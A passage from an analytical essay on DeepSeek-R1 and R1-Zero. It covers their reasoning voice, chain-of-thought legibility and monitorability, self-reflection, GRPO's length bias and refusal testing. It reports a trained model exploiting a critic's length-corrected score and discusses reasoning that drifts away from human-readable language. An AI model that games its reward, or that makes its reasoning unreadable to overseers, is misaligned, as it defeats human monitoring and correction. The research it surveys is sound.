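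The conversational voice also survived R1's first round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's supplement includes a mathematics solution from the 800,000 fine-tuning samples, whose reasoning responses came from Dev2. Its chain of thought begins "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem" and continues "Hmm, okay, let me break this down". DeepSeek chose this example, so it can't show how common the style was. But fine-tuning may have protected the voice in the same way it protected another model's habit of reasoning in Greek.

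For some of the general prompts in the fine-tuning data, DeepSeek gave written instructions for the style of the reasoning. It asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no markdown. The reasoning also had to begin with who the user was and what they needed, including needs they hadn't stated. One sample, for a request to write a poem, starts with "Okay, I need to help the user". DeepSeek-V3 generated the reasoning for these prompts, so this part of R1's style isn't edited R1-Zero reasoning. When R1 appears to consider what a user really wants, it is following a pattern that DeepSeek asked for. DeepSeek reports that this reasoning helped the model notice format constraints and interpret requests more precisely.

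The supplement says that R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and don't show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. It also warns that these patterns may give users "unwarranted trust" in the model. R1's frequent use of "I" is the clearest difference from R1-Zero that outcome reinforcement learning did not produce.

That conclusion applies to R1's particular voice, but a model can also sound human without anyone rewriting its reasoning. In DeepSeek's best-known example from R1-Zero's training, an intermediate version of the model interrupts its solution with the words "an aha moment I can flag here", in a tone DeepSeek calls anthropomorphic.

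In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter base model, using no reasoning written or annotated by people. The trained model wrote "brain fart" when it suspected a mistake, "I'll wing it" when it guessed, and "Genius Idea" as a heading. Tang and colleagues think these expressions came from internet forums in the pretraining text, but they don't report how often the base model already used them. The base model is also newer than V3-Base, so it may have learned from reasoning that R1 users had posted online. Reinforcement learning from a base model therefore doesn't always produce R1-Zero's restrained "we", and pretraining seems to determine much of the voice.

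### Why R1-Zero gave bare answers

The prompt template probably explains much of R1-Zero's habit of giving only the final answer after its chain of thought. A model that puts a single number between the answer tags has followed the template literally. The accuracy reward gave R1-Zero no incentive to add an explanation, since explaining a finished answer can't make it more correct. V3-Base may have given equally bare answers in the same template before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek doesn't report whether it did.

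DeepSeek's prompt for the cold-start summaries asked for the key steps, ruled out colloquial language and forbade phrases such as "thought process".

The mathematics sample from the supplement shows how the chain of thought differs from the summary. The chain of thought uses "I", includes a comparison to finding the shortest path in a staircase, and later expresses concern that the result is too simple. The summary uses "we" and presents the method in order, without the staircase comparison or the doubt.

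R1's users can read a clear, separate explanation even when the chain of thought is hard to follow, while R1-Zero's users have to read the chain of thought to learn anything beyond the answer. The lack of a separate explanation may account for part of R1-Zero's reputation for poor readability, even if its reasoning is no harder to follow than R1's.

### Does reinforcement learning make reasoning harder to follow?

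Outcome rewards don't directly train a model to write clearly for people, though they indirectly encourage some coherence, because the model has to build on its own earlier text to reach the answer. But the model may be able to use text that a person can't follow.

DeepSeek's best evidence that reinforcement learning harms readability comes from Dev2. DeepSeek found Dev2's output "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read" and had to filter it, despite the edited examples and the language consistency reward. Reinforcement learning may have undone some of the editing. But DeepSeek doesn't describe Dev1's output, and a few thousand examples may not have been enough to make Dev1 readable on hard problems. The filter also removed long paragraphs and blocks of code, which may be unattractive but aren't necessarily chaotic.

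ARC Prize found almost no incoherence in R1-Zero's reasoning on its grid puzzles, even though R1-Zero solved only 14% of them. This is a good sign, because a model's text would probably break down most often when it fails. ARC Prize concludes that a model can produce legible reasoning without fine-tuning in domains where answers are easy to verify, but needs fine-tuning to reason across a wider range of subjects. It notes that its puzzles resemble the mathematics and code R1-Zero was trained on.

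This conclusion rests on an informal impression. ARC Prize describes no rating scale and doesn't say how many responses its testers read. R1-Zero also used nearly twice as many tokens per puzzle as R1, and even coherent text of that length can be tiring to follow. ARC Prize suggests that reinforcement learning could lead a model to create a private language for a domain, but it gives no example from R1-Zero.

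DeepSeek and ARC Prize may both be right. If the puzzles were in English, they would have triggered little of the language mixing DeepSeek reported. Missing headings or bold type also wouldn't count as incoherence.

*Ring-Zero* includes a clearer demonstration of text degrading where the reward doesn't check it. Tang and colleagues first trained a 104-billion-parameter model with a format reward that required only a pair of tags around the reasoning. Responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat, because the model added endless garbled text after its answer. A stricter rule that also required tags around the answer and a proper stop after them prevented this. This isn't an example of illegible reasoning, since the garbled text came after the reasoning. But DeepSeek describes its own format reward only as a check on the reasoning tags, so the "endless repetition" mentioned in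 its model card could have a similar cause.

### The argument that illegible reasoning is unavoidable

A recent paper argues that outcome reinforcement learning allows unlimited movement away from human language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define a model's language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

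Here *x* is a prompt, π gives the model's probabilities for each chain of thought and answer, and *P* gives the probabilities for human writing. The drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do. Sullivan and Koller prove that a model can drift without limit while its reward keeps rising, because the reward doesn't depend on the chain of thought. Drift under fine-tuning is limited, because fine-tuning trains the model to match a fixed set of examples.

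They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers can't keep reasoning legible without giving up some performance. This is a much stronger claim, and it depends on the fact that their measure of drift includes answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time, and a model copies their reasoning word for word but answers correctly 99% of the time. Treating all wrong answers as one, its drift is

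$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.99}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.01}\approx 1.18$$

If the model improves to 99.99%, its drift rises to 3.01, although its written reasoning would be exactly the same. Sullivan and Koller recognize that drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if human reasoning leads to a wrong answer, a model that writes the same words and then gives the right answer must be using those words in a different sense. That is a fair point about problems that people usually get wrong, but it is no reason to expect less readable reasoning on problems that people can solve and explain.

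The proofs also don't establish how much drift happens in practice, so Sullivan and Koller ran an experiment. They trained copies of three small base models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, on school mathematics problems. Some copies were trained with reinforcement learning and others by fine-tuning on written solutions, with five random seeds for each method. Sullivan and Koller then cut each chain of thought off at ten points and asked three small chat models to guess the trained model's answer from the partial text, without seeing the question. They measured legibility by how often the chat models guessed that answer.

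| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Legibility compared with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.02 |

In the first column, a problem counts as solved if either the first or the last answer in the response was correct, since the base models often failed to stop. A negative number in the last column means that reasoning from reinforcement learning was less legible than reasoning from fine-tuning. Sullivan and Koller found the same pattern when they compared checkpoints with similar accuracy.

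They argue that reinforcement learning harms legibility when a model has to learn something new. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop, while Llama and Gemma had much more to learn. R1-Zero's large gain on AIME would put it closer to Llama and Gemma, so under their hypothesis we would expect some loss of legibility.

The experiment has the same weakness as a direct comparison between R1-Zero and R1. Its main scores compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on well-written solutions, and don't show how legible the base models were. Fine-tuning could have made Llama's reasoning clearer while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. The test also favors reasoning that restates the problem, because the chat models never saw the question.

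In the same experiment, Llama and Gemma models trained with reinforcement learning were worse than the fine-tuned models at guessing answers from the reasoning of models that differed from them only in random seed. Each reinforcement learning run seems to have developed some habits of its own. DeepSeek trained only one R1-Zero, and a second might have been hard to read in different ways.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that outcome rewards alone don't ensure that an outside checker can reach the same answer from a model's reasoning. When supervised training came first, however, the reasoning became easier to check during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used the same order for Dev1 and Dev2. If the finding applies to them, Dev2's steps may have become easier to check even while its presentation was chaotic.

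*Ring-Zero* provides some evidence that a model can learn to present its reasoning well without human editing. Tang and colleagues agree that the simplest form of reinforcement learning from a base model produces poorly structured text. But their trillion-parameter model began to divide its work into numbered steps with descriptive headings, although the prompt only told it to reason step by step. A smaller, 104-billion-parameter model needed a specially designed reward to do the same. An AI judge also preferred the larger model's reasoning to that of four other strong models on 90 AIME problems.

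The judge's preference can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone. Between rounds of reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues selected the model's shortest correct solutions, had the model cut redundant passages from them, and fine-tuned the base model on the result. This resembles DeepSeek's cold-start editing, except that the model did the editing instead of annotators.

### How readable is R1?

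Three studies have measured the legibility of R1's reasoning, and their results differ widely. The most favourable is *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* by Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), who used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to score chains of thought from 0 (unintelligible or in the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). R1 averaged 99.2% of the maximum on a set of difficult benchmarks, and 97.8% when a second Gemini model did the scoring. One of its few faults was that it occasionally switched to Chinese.

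The test is easy to pass because it doesn't penalize length or wrong turns as long as a person could follow them. Emmons and colleagues also tested only correct responses, because failed attempts can be muddled for reasons unrelated to legibility. All five models scored above 97% with the first rater, so the scores barely distinguish them.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured whether weaker models could use a reasoning model's chain of thought. They gave two small models progressively longer portions of it and recorded how often each could finish the problem correctly. Across 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models, R1 ranked third on this measure, eleventh for brevity and eighth for avoiding repetition.

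DeepSeek's fine-tuned Qwen model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, ranked only tenth for usefulness to the weaker models, although it was trained on the same 800,000 samples as Dev3. Training on those samples evidently doesn't guarantee reasoning that a weaker model can use. R1's advantage might come from its larger size or its final round of reinforcement learning.

Human readers found R1's chains of thought harder to follow than short summaries of them. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed people five questions about which events overlapped in time, each with an answer and reasoning. One group of 25 saw R1's chains of thought, and another saw summaries of them in under 100 words. On a scale of 1 to 5, readers rated their understanding of the reasoning at 3.46 for the chains of thought and 4.55 for the summaries. They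 rated mental demand at 4.65 for the chains of thought and 2.87 for the summaries.

Bhambri and colleagues also fine-tuned four small models on each kind of text, and R1's full chains of thought gave the best accuracy in three of them. Text that people find tiring can evidently still be good training data. But the questions required only one or two facts from a short passage, so long deliberation was bound to look excessive, and readers might value it more in a difficult proof.

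These results are consistent if R1's individual sentences are clear but its whole chain of thought is hard to read. DeepSeek's editing put the text in one language and made its tone friendlier, and the separate summary let users skip the full text. None of the three studies includes R1-Zero, so they can't show how much the editing improved legibility.

Emmons and colleagues published their complete scoring prompt, which researchers could apply to V3-Base, R1-Zero and R1 on the same questions. They would need to score language switches separately, because the prompt assigns zero to a clear chain of thought in the wrong language, just as it does to gibberish. If V3-Base's reasoning turned out to be as hard to follow as R1-Zero's, the problem would have come from the base model, and reinforcement learning would only have left it in place.

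## Self-correction and length of the reasoning

R1-Zero's best-known habit is to stop mid-solution, write "wait" and recheck a step. DeepSeek attributes this to reinforcement learning alone and reports that it became more common as responses grew longer. The two trends are hard to separate, because a longer response has more room for any word, including "wait".

DeepSeek's famous "aha moment" shows a model reconsidering its work but not fixing a mistake, which makes it weaker evidence of self-correction than its name suggests. In the response that *DeepSeek-R1* prints, an intermediate version of R1-Zero is asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides twice and reaches a fourth-degree equation, then writes "Wait, wait. Wait.", announces its aha moment and starts again from the original equation with the same first step. The algebra before the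 interruption was correct, and the printed excerpt stops before the model reaches an answer.

### Counting reflective words

To track reflection throughout the run, DeepSeek asked three experts to suggest words that signal it and merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

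Several of the ten words are common in mathematical writing. A model that writes "evaluate the integral" adds to the count without reconsidering anything, and almost any long argument contains "but" and "however".

DeepSeek also doesn't say whether it counted the words per response or per token, which matters because R1-Zero's responses are much longer than V3-Base's. Liu and colleagues gave both models the same 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition-style problems, and measured the average response length in characters, excluding responses that hit the length limit.

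| Responses | V3-Base | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |
| Unformatted | 881 | 7,870 | 8.9 times |

If DeepSeek counted reflective words per response, their number grew slightly less than the length of the text, and R1-Zero uses them no more often per token than V3-Base. Reinforcement learning would then have made the responses longer, and the reflective words would have come with the extra text. If DeepSeek counted per token, a typical response would contain roughly 40 to 55 times as many reflective words as before training. The comparison is rough, since DeepSeek's word counts and the response lengths probably come from different questions. Anyone with enough hardware could settle this by running both models and counting the ten words per thousand tokens.

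Growth in length poorly explains the pattern in the use of "wait", because a word that was nearly absent would still be rare after an eightfold increase.

### The longer limit

R1-Zero's accuracy and response length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the response limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. DeepSeek says only that the spikes in the model's use of "wait" came "after step 8000", so they may have begun with the new limit.

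Part of the jump in length would have happened even if the model had not changed. A response that needed 50,000 tokens was cut off at 32,768 before step 8,200 but could run to its full length afterwards.

The new limit also changed which responses training reinforced. Suppose the model writes 16 responses to a hard question. Four reach the right answer within the old limit, another four would reach it after 40,000 tokens, and eight are wrong. Under the old limit, the four long responses are cut off before they answer and count as wrong, so each has an advantage of −0.58. Under the new limit, eight responses are right, and each has an advantage of +1. Training now reinforces whatever made the long responses long, including any habit of double-checking that it discouraged a few steps earlier.

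DeepSeek takes the pattern in the use of "wait" as a sign that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages in training. The higher length limit explains the spikes at least as well. But it can't explain how the habit began, because R1-Zero was already using "wait" occasionally by step 4,000, or why responses grew steadily longer before step 8,200. A second run with the old limit would have shown how much of the later increase depended on the higher one. Dev2 was trained with the old limit throughout, but DeepSeek doesn't report its use of reflective words or its response lengths.

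### Self-reflection in the base model

Liu and colleagues tested whether the habit existed before reinforcement learning began. They ran V3-Base on the 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's template and found that it already produced "a decent amount of self-reflections". In one response, it wrote "Aha!" when it found a useful identity. In another, about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "awkward silence" between asterisks, followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In a third, it decided to check the problem's conditions again.

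Liu and colleagues used a stricter method than DeepSeek's word count. They excluded "wait" and "try again", which often appear without any real reflection, and searched for about fifteen more specific expressions, such as "recheck", "reconsider" and "think again". Even these can appear without reflection, as in one response that used "check again" only to describe trying successive values of a number. So they also had GPT-4o-mini judge each response, and combined the two methods to filter out each other's errors.

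The results don't show how often a single response from V3-Base contains reflection. They count a question if at least one of eight responses to it does, which can make reflection look much more common than it is. If 10% of responses contain reflection, independently of one another, 57% of questions will be counted. Even at 1%, about 8% will be.

V3-Base already showed some self-reflection, and R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions. This supports the view that reinforcement learning amplified self-reflection rather than creating it.

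Pretraining also seems to determine how a model expresses reflection. The Qwen base models often wrote "re-evaluate", "re-examine" and "verify again", which never appeared in the DeepSeek base models' responses. Llama models tended to use "think again". Counting a fixed list of words may therefore miss reflection in some model families. DeepSeek's rising count of "wait" could partly reflect a change in vocabulary, with R1-Zero coming to use mostly one of several phrases that V3-Base used for the same purpose.

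### Does reflection lead to correct answers?

If self-reflection helps a model solve problems, rewards for correct answers should make it more common. To test whether it does help, Liu and colleagues selected questions on which R1-Zero had reflected in at least one of eight attempts, and sampled 100 responses to each. On nearly half of these questions, responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

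R1-Zero solves about 96% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, so reflection had little room to improve accuracy on many of the questions. A model may also reflect mainly when it is already having difficulty. Responses with reflection would then be less accurate on average than the others even if reflecting corrected some of them, just as people who see a doctor are less healthy on average than people who don't.

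*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), which examined any change of approach in the middle of a chain of thought, found a less favourable pattern in other models. Such changes were rare, and responses that contained one were less accurate across models and subjects. This held at different stages of training. Genuine "aha" moments, in which performance also improves at the change of approach, were "vanishingly rare".

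Outcome rewards can teach a model to correct itself even when revised responses are right less often than unrevised ones. Suppose that 8 of 16 responses reach the correct answer without mistakes or revision, while the other 8 contain a mistake. Four of those 8 revise, and 2 of them end up correct. The 4 that don't revise are all wrong. Revised responses are then right 50% of the time and unrevised ones 67% of the time. But among the responses with a mistake, the advantages of the 4 that revised add up to −1.03, and those of the 4 that didn't add up to −5.16. Training therefore discourages revising much less than carrying on, so revising becomes more common after a mistake.

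The effect of training therefore depends on whether revising helps in the situations where the model does it. Comparing the first and last answers within a response comes closer to measuring this. *AhaPro* (2026) makes this comparison on rebus puzzles, which represent a word or phrase with pictures and letters. The first answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 4.5% of the time, and its last answer was right 15.9% of the time. It corrected 11.9% of its wrong first answers and never abandoned a right one. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gained almost nothing, because it corrected 4.0% of its wrong first answers and changed 4.1% of its right ones to wrong ones.

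These models are much newer than R1-Zero and had other kinds of training, so their results can't show what reinforcement learning did to R1-Zero. They do show that the value of reconsidering an answer varies greatly between models. Nobody has published the accuracy of R1-Zero's answers before and after it reconsiders them.

### How the algorithm can favour long wrong answers

R1-Zero's responses may also have grown for a reason unrelated to the value of thinking longer. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO has a built-in length bias. In the version of the formula they analyse, the algorithm averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over the group:

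$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Here |*o*| is the number of tokens in a response, and *ρ* is the probability ratio for a single token. Dividing by |*o*| spreads a response's advantage over all its tokens, so each token in a long response has less influence. In a group with 4 correct responses out of 16, each wrong response has an advantage of −0.58. The push on each of its tokens depends on its length:

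| Wrong response | Push per token, with the division | Push per token, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | −0.00058 | −0.58 |
| 10,000 tokens | −0.000058 | −0.58 |

Suppose the model reaches a point where half the time it answers, for a total of 1,000 tokens, and half the time it writes "wait" and continues to 10,000. Both lead to a wrong answer. Without the division by response length, training penalizes the two choices equally and their relative probabilities stay the same. With it, the penalty for answering is ten times the penalty for writing "wait", so the model learns to keep going even though doing so never produced a right answer.

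Among correct responses, however, the bias favours short ones. With an advantage of 1.73, the push on each token is 0.00173 in a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.000173 in one of 10,000. If long and short responses to a question are equally likely to be right, the effects on correct and incorrect responses cancel on average, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. The bias therefore lengthens responses mainly when the model can detect signs that it is probably going wrong, such as a result that doesn't fit the question. If long responses are more often wrong, dividing by length weakens the pressure to shorten them.

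Liu, Yin and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan write in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) that the bias does not have a very significant impact on training, because the contributions of right and wrong responses are generally balanced within a GRPO step.

### The corrected algorithm

The correction that Liu and colleagues propose is called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It replaces the division by response length with division by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. It also drops the standard deviation from the advantage, leaving

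$$\tilde{A}_i=r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

The standard deviation is small when nearly all the responses to a question are right or nearly all are wrong, so dividing by it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. If 1 response out of 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87 under GRPO and 0.94 under Dr. GRPO. If 4 are correct, each has an advantage of 1.73 under GRPO and 0.75 under Dr. GRPO. A correct response therefore gets 2.2 times as much weight in the first case as in the second under GRPO, but 1.25 times as much under Dr. GRPO.

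Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on MATH problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, using R1-Zero's template and rewarding only correct answers. Responses grew longer in both runs while the reward was rising. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward gains had slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO kept the length under control. On the test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same.

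This is fairly good evidence that the reward and the algorithm both affect length. The growth that remained under Dr. GRPO probably came from the reward, because longer responses were more often right. The extra growth under GRPO came from the algorithm. But Dr. GRPO changes two things, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the division by length. The model was also far smaller than R1-Zero and wrote much shorter responses.

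The same bias may have affected experiments that appeared to confirm DeepSeek's result. Liu and colleagues found that five popular open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm, all divided the loss by response length, although PPO's published formula doesn't. Growth in response length across several such experiments is therefore weaker evidence about the reward's effect than it seems.

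### Did DeepSeek divide by length?

The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* compares the probabilities of whole responses without dividing by length, so, taken literally, it doesn't have the bias that Liu and colleagues describe. They analysed the formula from DeepSeek's 2024 paper on mathematics, which introduced GRPO and includes that division.

But DeepSeek probably didn't run exactly the printed formula. Its researchers say that a low clipping limit would cut off learning from "a significant number of tokens", which suggests that their code applies the limit to each token separately. A limit on whole responses would also be awkward to use. If training raised the probability of every token in a 10,000-token response by 0.1%, the ratio for the whole response would be 1.001 to the power of 10,000, or about 22,000, far above the limit of 11 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning.

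If the printed formula is shorthand for a calculation on individual tokens, the actual code may well have averaged over each response, as the 2024 formula does. It may instead have summed over the tokens or divided by a constant. Outsiders can't check the code because, as ARC Prize points out, DeepSeek did not publish a reproducible way to make the weights from scratch. The length bias plausibly contributed to the growth in R1-Zero's response length, but this has not been established.

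DeepSeek's researchers think the choice of algorithm can affect response length. PPO subtracts a small KL penalty from the reward at each token for moving away from the reference model, so the penalties add up over a long response. If the penalty averaged 0.00002 per token, a response of 1,000 tokens would lose 0.02 and one of 20,000 tokens would lose 0.4, a large part of the reward for a correct answer. DeepSeek suggests that this may stop responses from growing. GRPO instead adds the KL penalty to the training objective separately from the reward, which removes one restraint on length.

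### What makes responses grow or shrink

The strongest sign that R1-Zero's reward favoured longer reasoning is that accuracy kept rising on the hardest problems after levelling off on easier ones. On MATH levels 1 to 3, accuracy quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. On level 5, the hardest, it rose from about 55% to 90% during training. More working should help most on hard problems, and R1-Zero's responses lengthened as it learned to solve them. This doesn't prove that the extra length caused the improvement, because the model may also have learned better methods.

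On other tasks, training can make responses shorter. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) used ordinary GRPO to train a model to reason about sound recordings. Its responses shrank almost to nothing, because it could earn the reward with a short answer and no reasoning. When training instead rewarded the quality of the reasoning, without a penalty for length, the responses grew out of control.

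The training questions can also affect whether responses get longer or shorter. Liu, Yin and colleagues used GSPO, an algorithm related to GRPO, to train a model that handles both images and text. Its responses became much shorter when it trained on questions about charts, diagrams and science, but grew longer when the researchers added harder mathematics problems. R1-Zero's questions included olympiad mathematics and competitive programming, so its training data would have favoured longer responses.

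In the same study, GRPO lengthened the model's responses, while GSPO shortened them under otherwise identical settings. The researchers then multiplied each response's contribution in GSPO by its length, which cancels the algorithm's division by length. This raised the average response from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens in one text model and from 6,757 to 11,014 in another, and accuracy improved in both. Removing a length bias can therefore make responses longer or shorter, depending on which responses dominate the training. Here correct responses dominated, and the division had been favouring the short ones among them.

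Average length also doesn't show whether correct or incorrect responses are growing. *Residual Advantage* (2026) tracked the two separately while training a model with 4 billion parameters. Correct responses stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average, while incorrect ones grew to between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the limit. The reward penalized length only in correct responses, so it didn't discourage long incorrect ones. This was a single run that also used guidance from a stronger model, but R1-Zero's reward didn't penalize long incorrect responses either. DeepSeek plots only the overall average length during R1-Zero's training, so some of the growth in "thinking time" may come from incorrect responses getting longer.

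These experiments show that the effect of outcome reinforcement learning on response length varies. The training lengthens responses when the problems require extended working and the model has room for it, and the algorithm can increase or reduce that growth. Measuring how much the algorithm contributed to the growth in R1-Zero would require repeating the run with Dr. GRPO.

### Why R1 reasons at less length

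R1 uses fewer tokens than R1-Zero to reach its answers. On the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, R1 used an average of about 6,000 tokens per task and solved 15.8% of the tasks, while R1-Zero used about 11,000 and solved 14%.

R1's weights went through fewer than a fifth as many reinforcement learning steps as R1-Zero's, so they had less time to drift towards longer responses. Before those steps, R1 had also learned a typical length by imitating fine-tuning data in which the mathematics samples averaged 6,094 tokens and no sample exceeded 32,768.

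DeepSeek kept only the correct answers, which may have shortened the data further. On the MATH test, R1-Zero's correct responses were about 40% shorter than its incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues think this is mainly because hard questions need longer responses and also produce more mistakes. If the same was true of Dev2, discarding its wrong responses would have lowered the average length. But DeepSeek reports no response lengths for Dev1, Dev2 or Dev3, so we can't tell at which stage the reasoning became shorter.

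R1 still often writes more than it needs to. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* calls its repeated checking of the same idea "rumination". In one school-level problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and R1 has to find the total. It soon gets the answer, 3, but questions the meaning of "half that much" several times before giving it. In a harder problem about seating eight people around a table, R1 finds the correct answer, 720, early on. It then considers other approaches that give 240 and 480, and is still comparing them after 20 rounds of reconsideration.

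*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that each problem had a range of reasoning lengths in which R1 was most accurate, and that its accuracy fell when it reasoned for longer. R1 also struggled to keep to a token limit stated in the prompt. These findings describe a tendency to keep reasoning after it stops helping, but they don't show that reinforcement learning caused it. The paper didn't test R1-Zero, and it warns that data selection and fine-tuning may have shaped R1's human-like patterns of reasoning.

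### Long reasoning and long answers

A model can reason at length and still give short answers. R1-Zero reasons for longer than R1 but gives barer answers, and a token count for the whole response can't show this difference.

Rewards for correct answers and rewards for pleasing answers also affect length differently. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares several models trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. On MATH-500, responses stayed close to the base model's average of 466 tokens whichever reward was used. On AlpacaEval's everyday requests, models rewarded for checkable answers wrote about 440 tokens, compared with the base model's 668. Models trained with a learned reward model had averages that ranged from 400 tokens after training on mathematics prompts to 729 after training on chat prompts.

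R1's last stage included both kinds of reward. DeepSeek had matched the lengths of answers in its helpfulness data, but a small bias can remain even then. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), researchers rewarded a model with a continuous score from a trained critic and corrected the score for length by different amounts. Responses became 35.2% shorter with the weakest correction and 33.6% longer with the strongest, with the other two runs in between. The researchers attribute both changes to the model exploiting the score, since neither the shorter nor the longer answers were more correct. DeepSeek doesn't report how the length of R1's summaries changed during its 400 steps of preference training.

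R1 thinks for longer on harder questions. DeepSeek reports that it uses fewer than 100 thinking tokens for "1 + 1 = ?", fewer than 7,000 for simple competition problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. DeepSeek says the model learned to do this in order to succeed on difficult tasks. That explanation is plausible for competition problems, because DeepSeek gave R1 no explicit instruction about how long to think.

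For sums, however, the cold-start data included short responses from DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek gives "1 + 1 = ?" as an example of such a question. In one of the worked examples that DeepSeek gave DeepSeek-V3 to follow, the chain of thought for 1 plus 2 is three short sentences. The short responses must have influenced R1 indirectly, through Dev2's responses, unless DeepSeek also included such sums in the 800,000 samples. R1's brevity on "1 + 1 = ?" is therefore at least partly taught, and the robe problem shows that it doesn't extend even to slightly harder arithmetic. R1-Zero saw none of these examples, but DeepSeek doesn't report how many tokens it uses to add 1 and 1.

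## Harmlessness and refusals

The safety report in *DeepSeek-R1* gives results for R1, the chat assistant DeepSeek-V3 and models from other companies, but not for R1-Zero, V3-Base or the three Dev checkpoints. DeepSeek's figures therefore can't show how pure reinforcement learning affected harmlessness.

Several outside groups have tested how R1 responds to harmful requests, but nobody appears to have published a sound safety test of R1-Zero. Such a test would be easy to design because the weights of both V3-Base and R1-Zero are public. Researchers could give both models the same harmful requests in R1-Zero's template and count how often each model gives harmful help, refuses, or produces text that does neither, as base models often do.

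A response can be harmless without being a refusal, such as when a model answers a risky question with a warning and general information. DeepSeek prefers such responses. In one of its tests, a safe answer earns 5 points, a refusal 4 and an unsafe answer 0.

### Never trained, or worn away

A model may comply with harmful requests because it was never trained to refuse them, or because later training weakened refusals it had learned. In the first case, a developer can add safety training after reinforcement learning and lose nothing. In the second, reinforcement learning undoes part of any safety training that came before it. You can't tell which happened from how often the finished model complies.

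R1-Zero could only be an example of the first case, because V3-Base had no refusal training to lose. V3-Base's pretraining text probably included some refusals among the answers from OpenAI models, so its refusal rate may not be exactly zero, but that is very different from a habit that a developer has deliberately trained.

Results from other base models give some idea of what to expect. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested several Qwen models on 1,418 unsafe prompts from five collections, adding "Let's think step by step" to each prompt. A separate model classified each response as harmful or not. Across the five collections, the base model Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful responses to 26.0% of the prompts, compared with 14.5% for its chat version. The figure was 59.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra mathematical pretraining.

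The classifier's instructions count only unambiguous cases as harmful, so a vague or rambling reply passes as harmless. The 26.0% therefore doesn't mean that the base model refused the other 74%. The two base models also differ so much that it is risky to guess V3-Base's rate from either.

Cho and colleagues also tested versions of these base models after reinforcement learning on mathematics, including two from *SimpleRL-Zoo*. These are the closest stand-ins for R1-Zero. The share of harmful responses rose from 26.0% to 28.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, which could be due to chance, and fell from 59.8% to 51.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Neither result suggests that rewarding correct answers makes a base model more willing to do harm, but the training was far shorter than R1-Zero's.

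R1-Zero could still give more harmful responses than V3-Base simply because training taught it to answer whatever question appears in the template. A model that reliably answers questions will more often give harmful answers to harmful ones. A higher rate would then show that R1-Zero had learned to respond, not that its attitude to harm had changed.

### How DeepSeek trained R1 to be safe

For the safety reward model, *DeepSeek-R1* describes a dataset of 106,000 prompts with responses that models had written. Each response carried a label of "safe" or "unsafe" under DeepSeek's guidelines. The helpfulness reward model learned from pairs of responses, but the safety model learned to judge each response by itself. DeepSeek doesn't print the loss. The usual one for this task is

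$$L=-\big[\,y\log\sigma(r)+(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(r))\,\big]$$

where *r* is the model's score, σ turns it into a probability that the response is safe, and *y* is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. This suits safety better than comparing pairs. If both responses to a dangerous question are dangerous, one of them still wins the comparison, whereas separate labels can mark both as unsafe.

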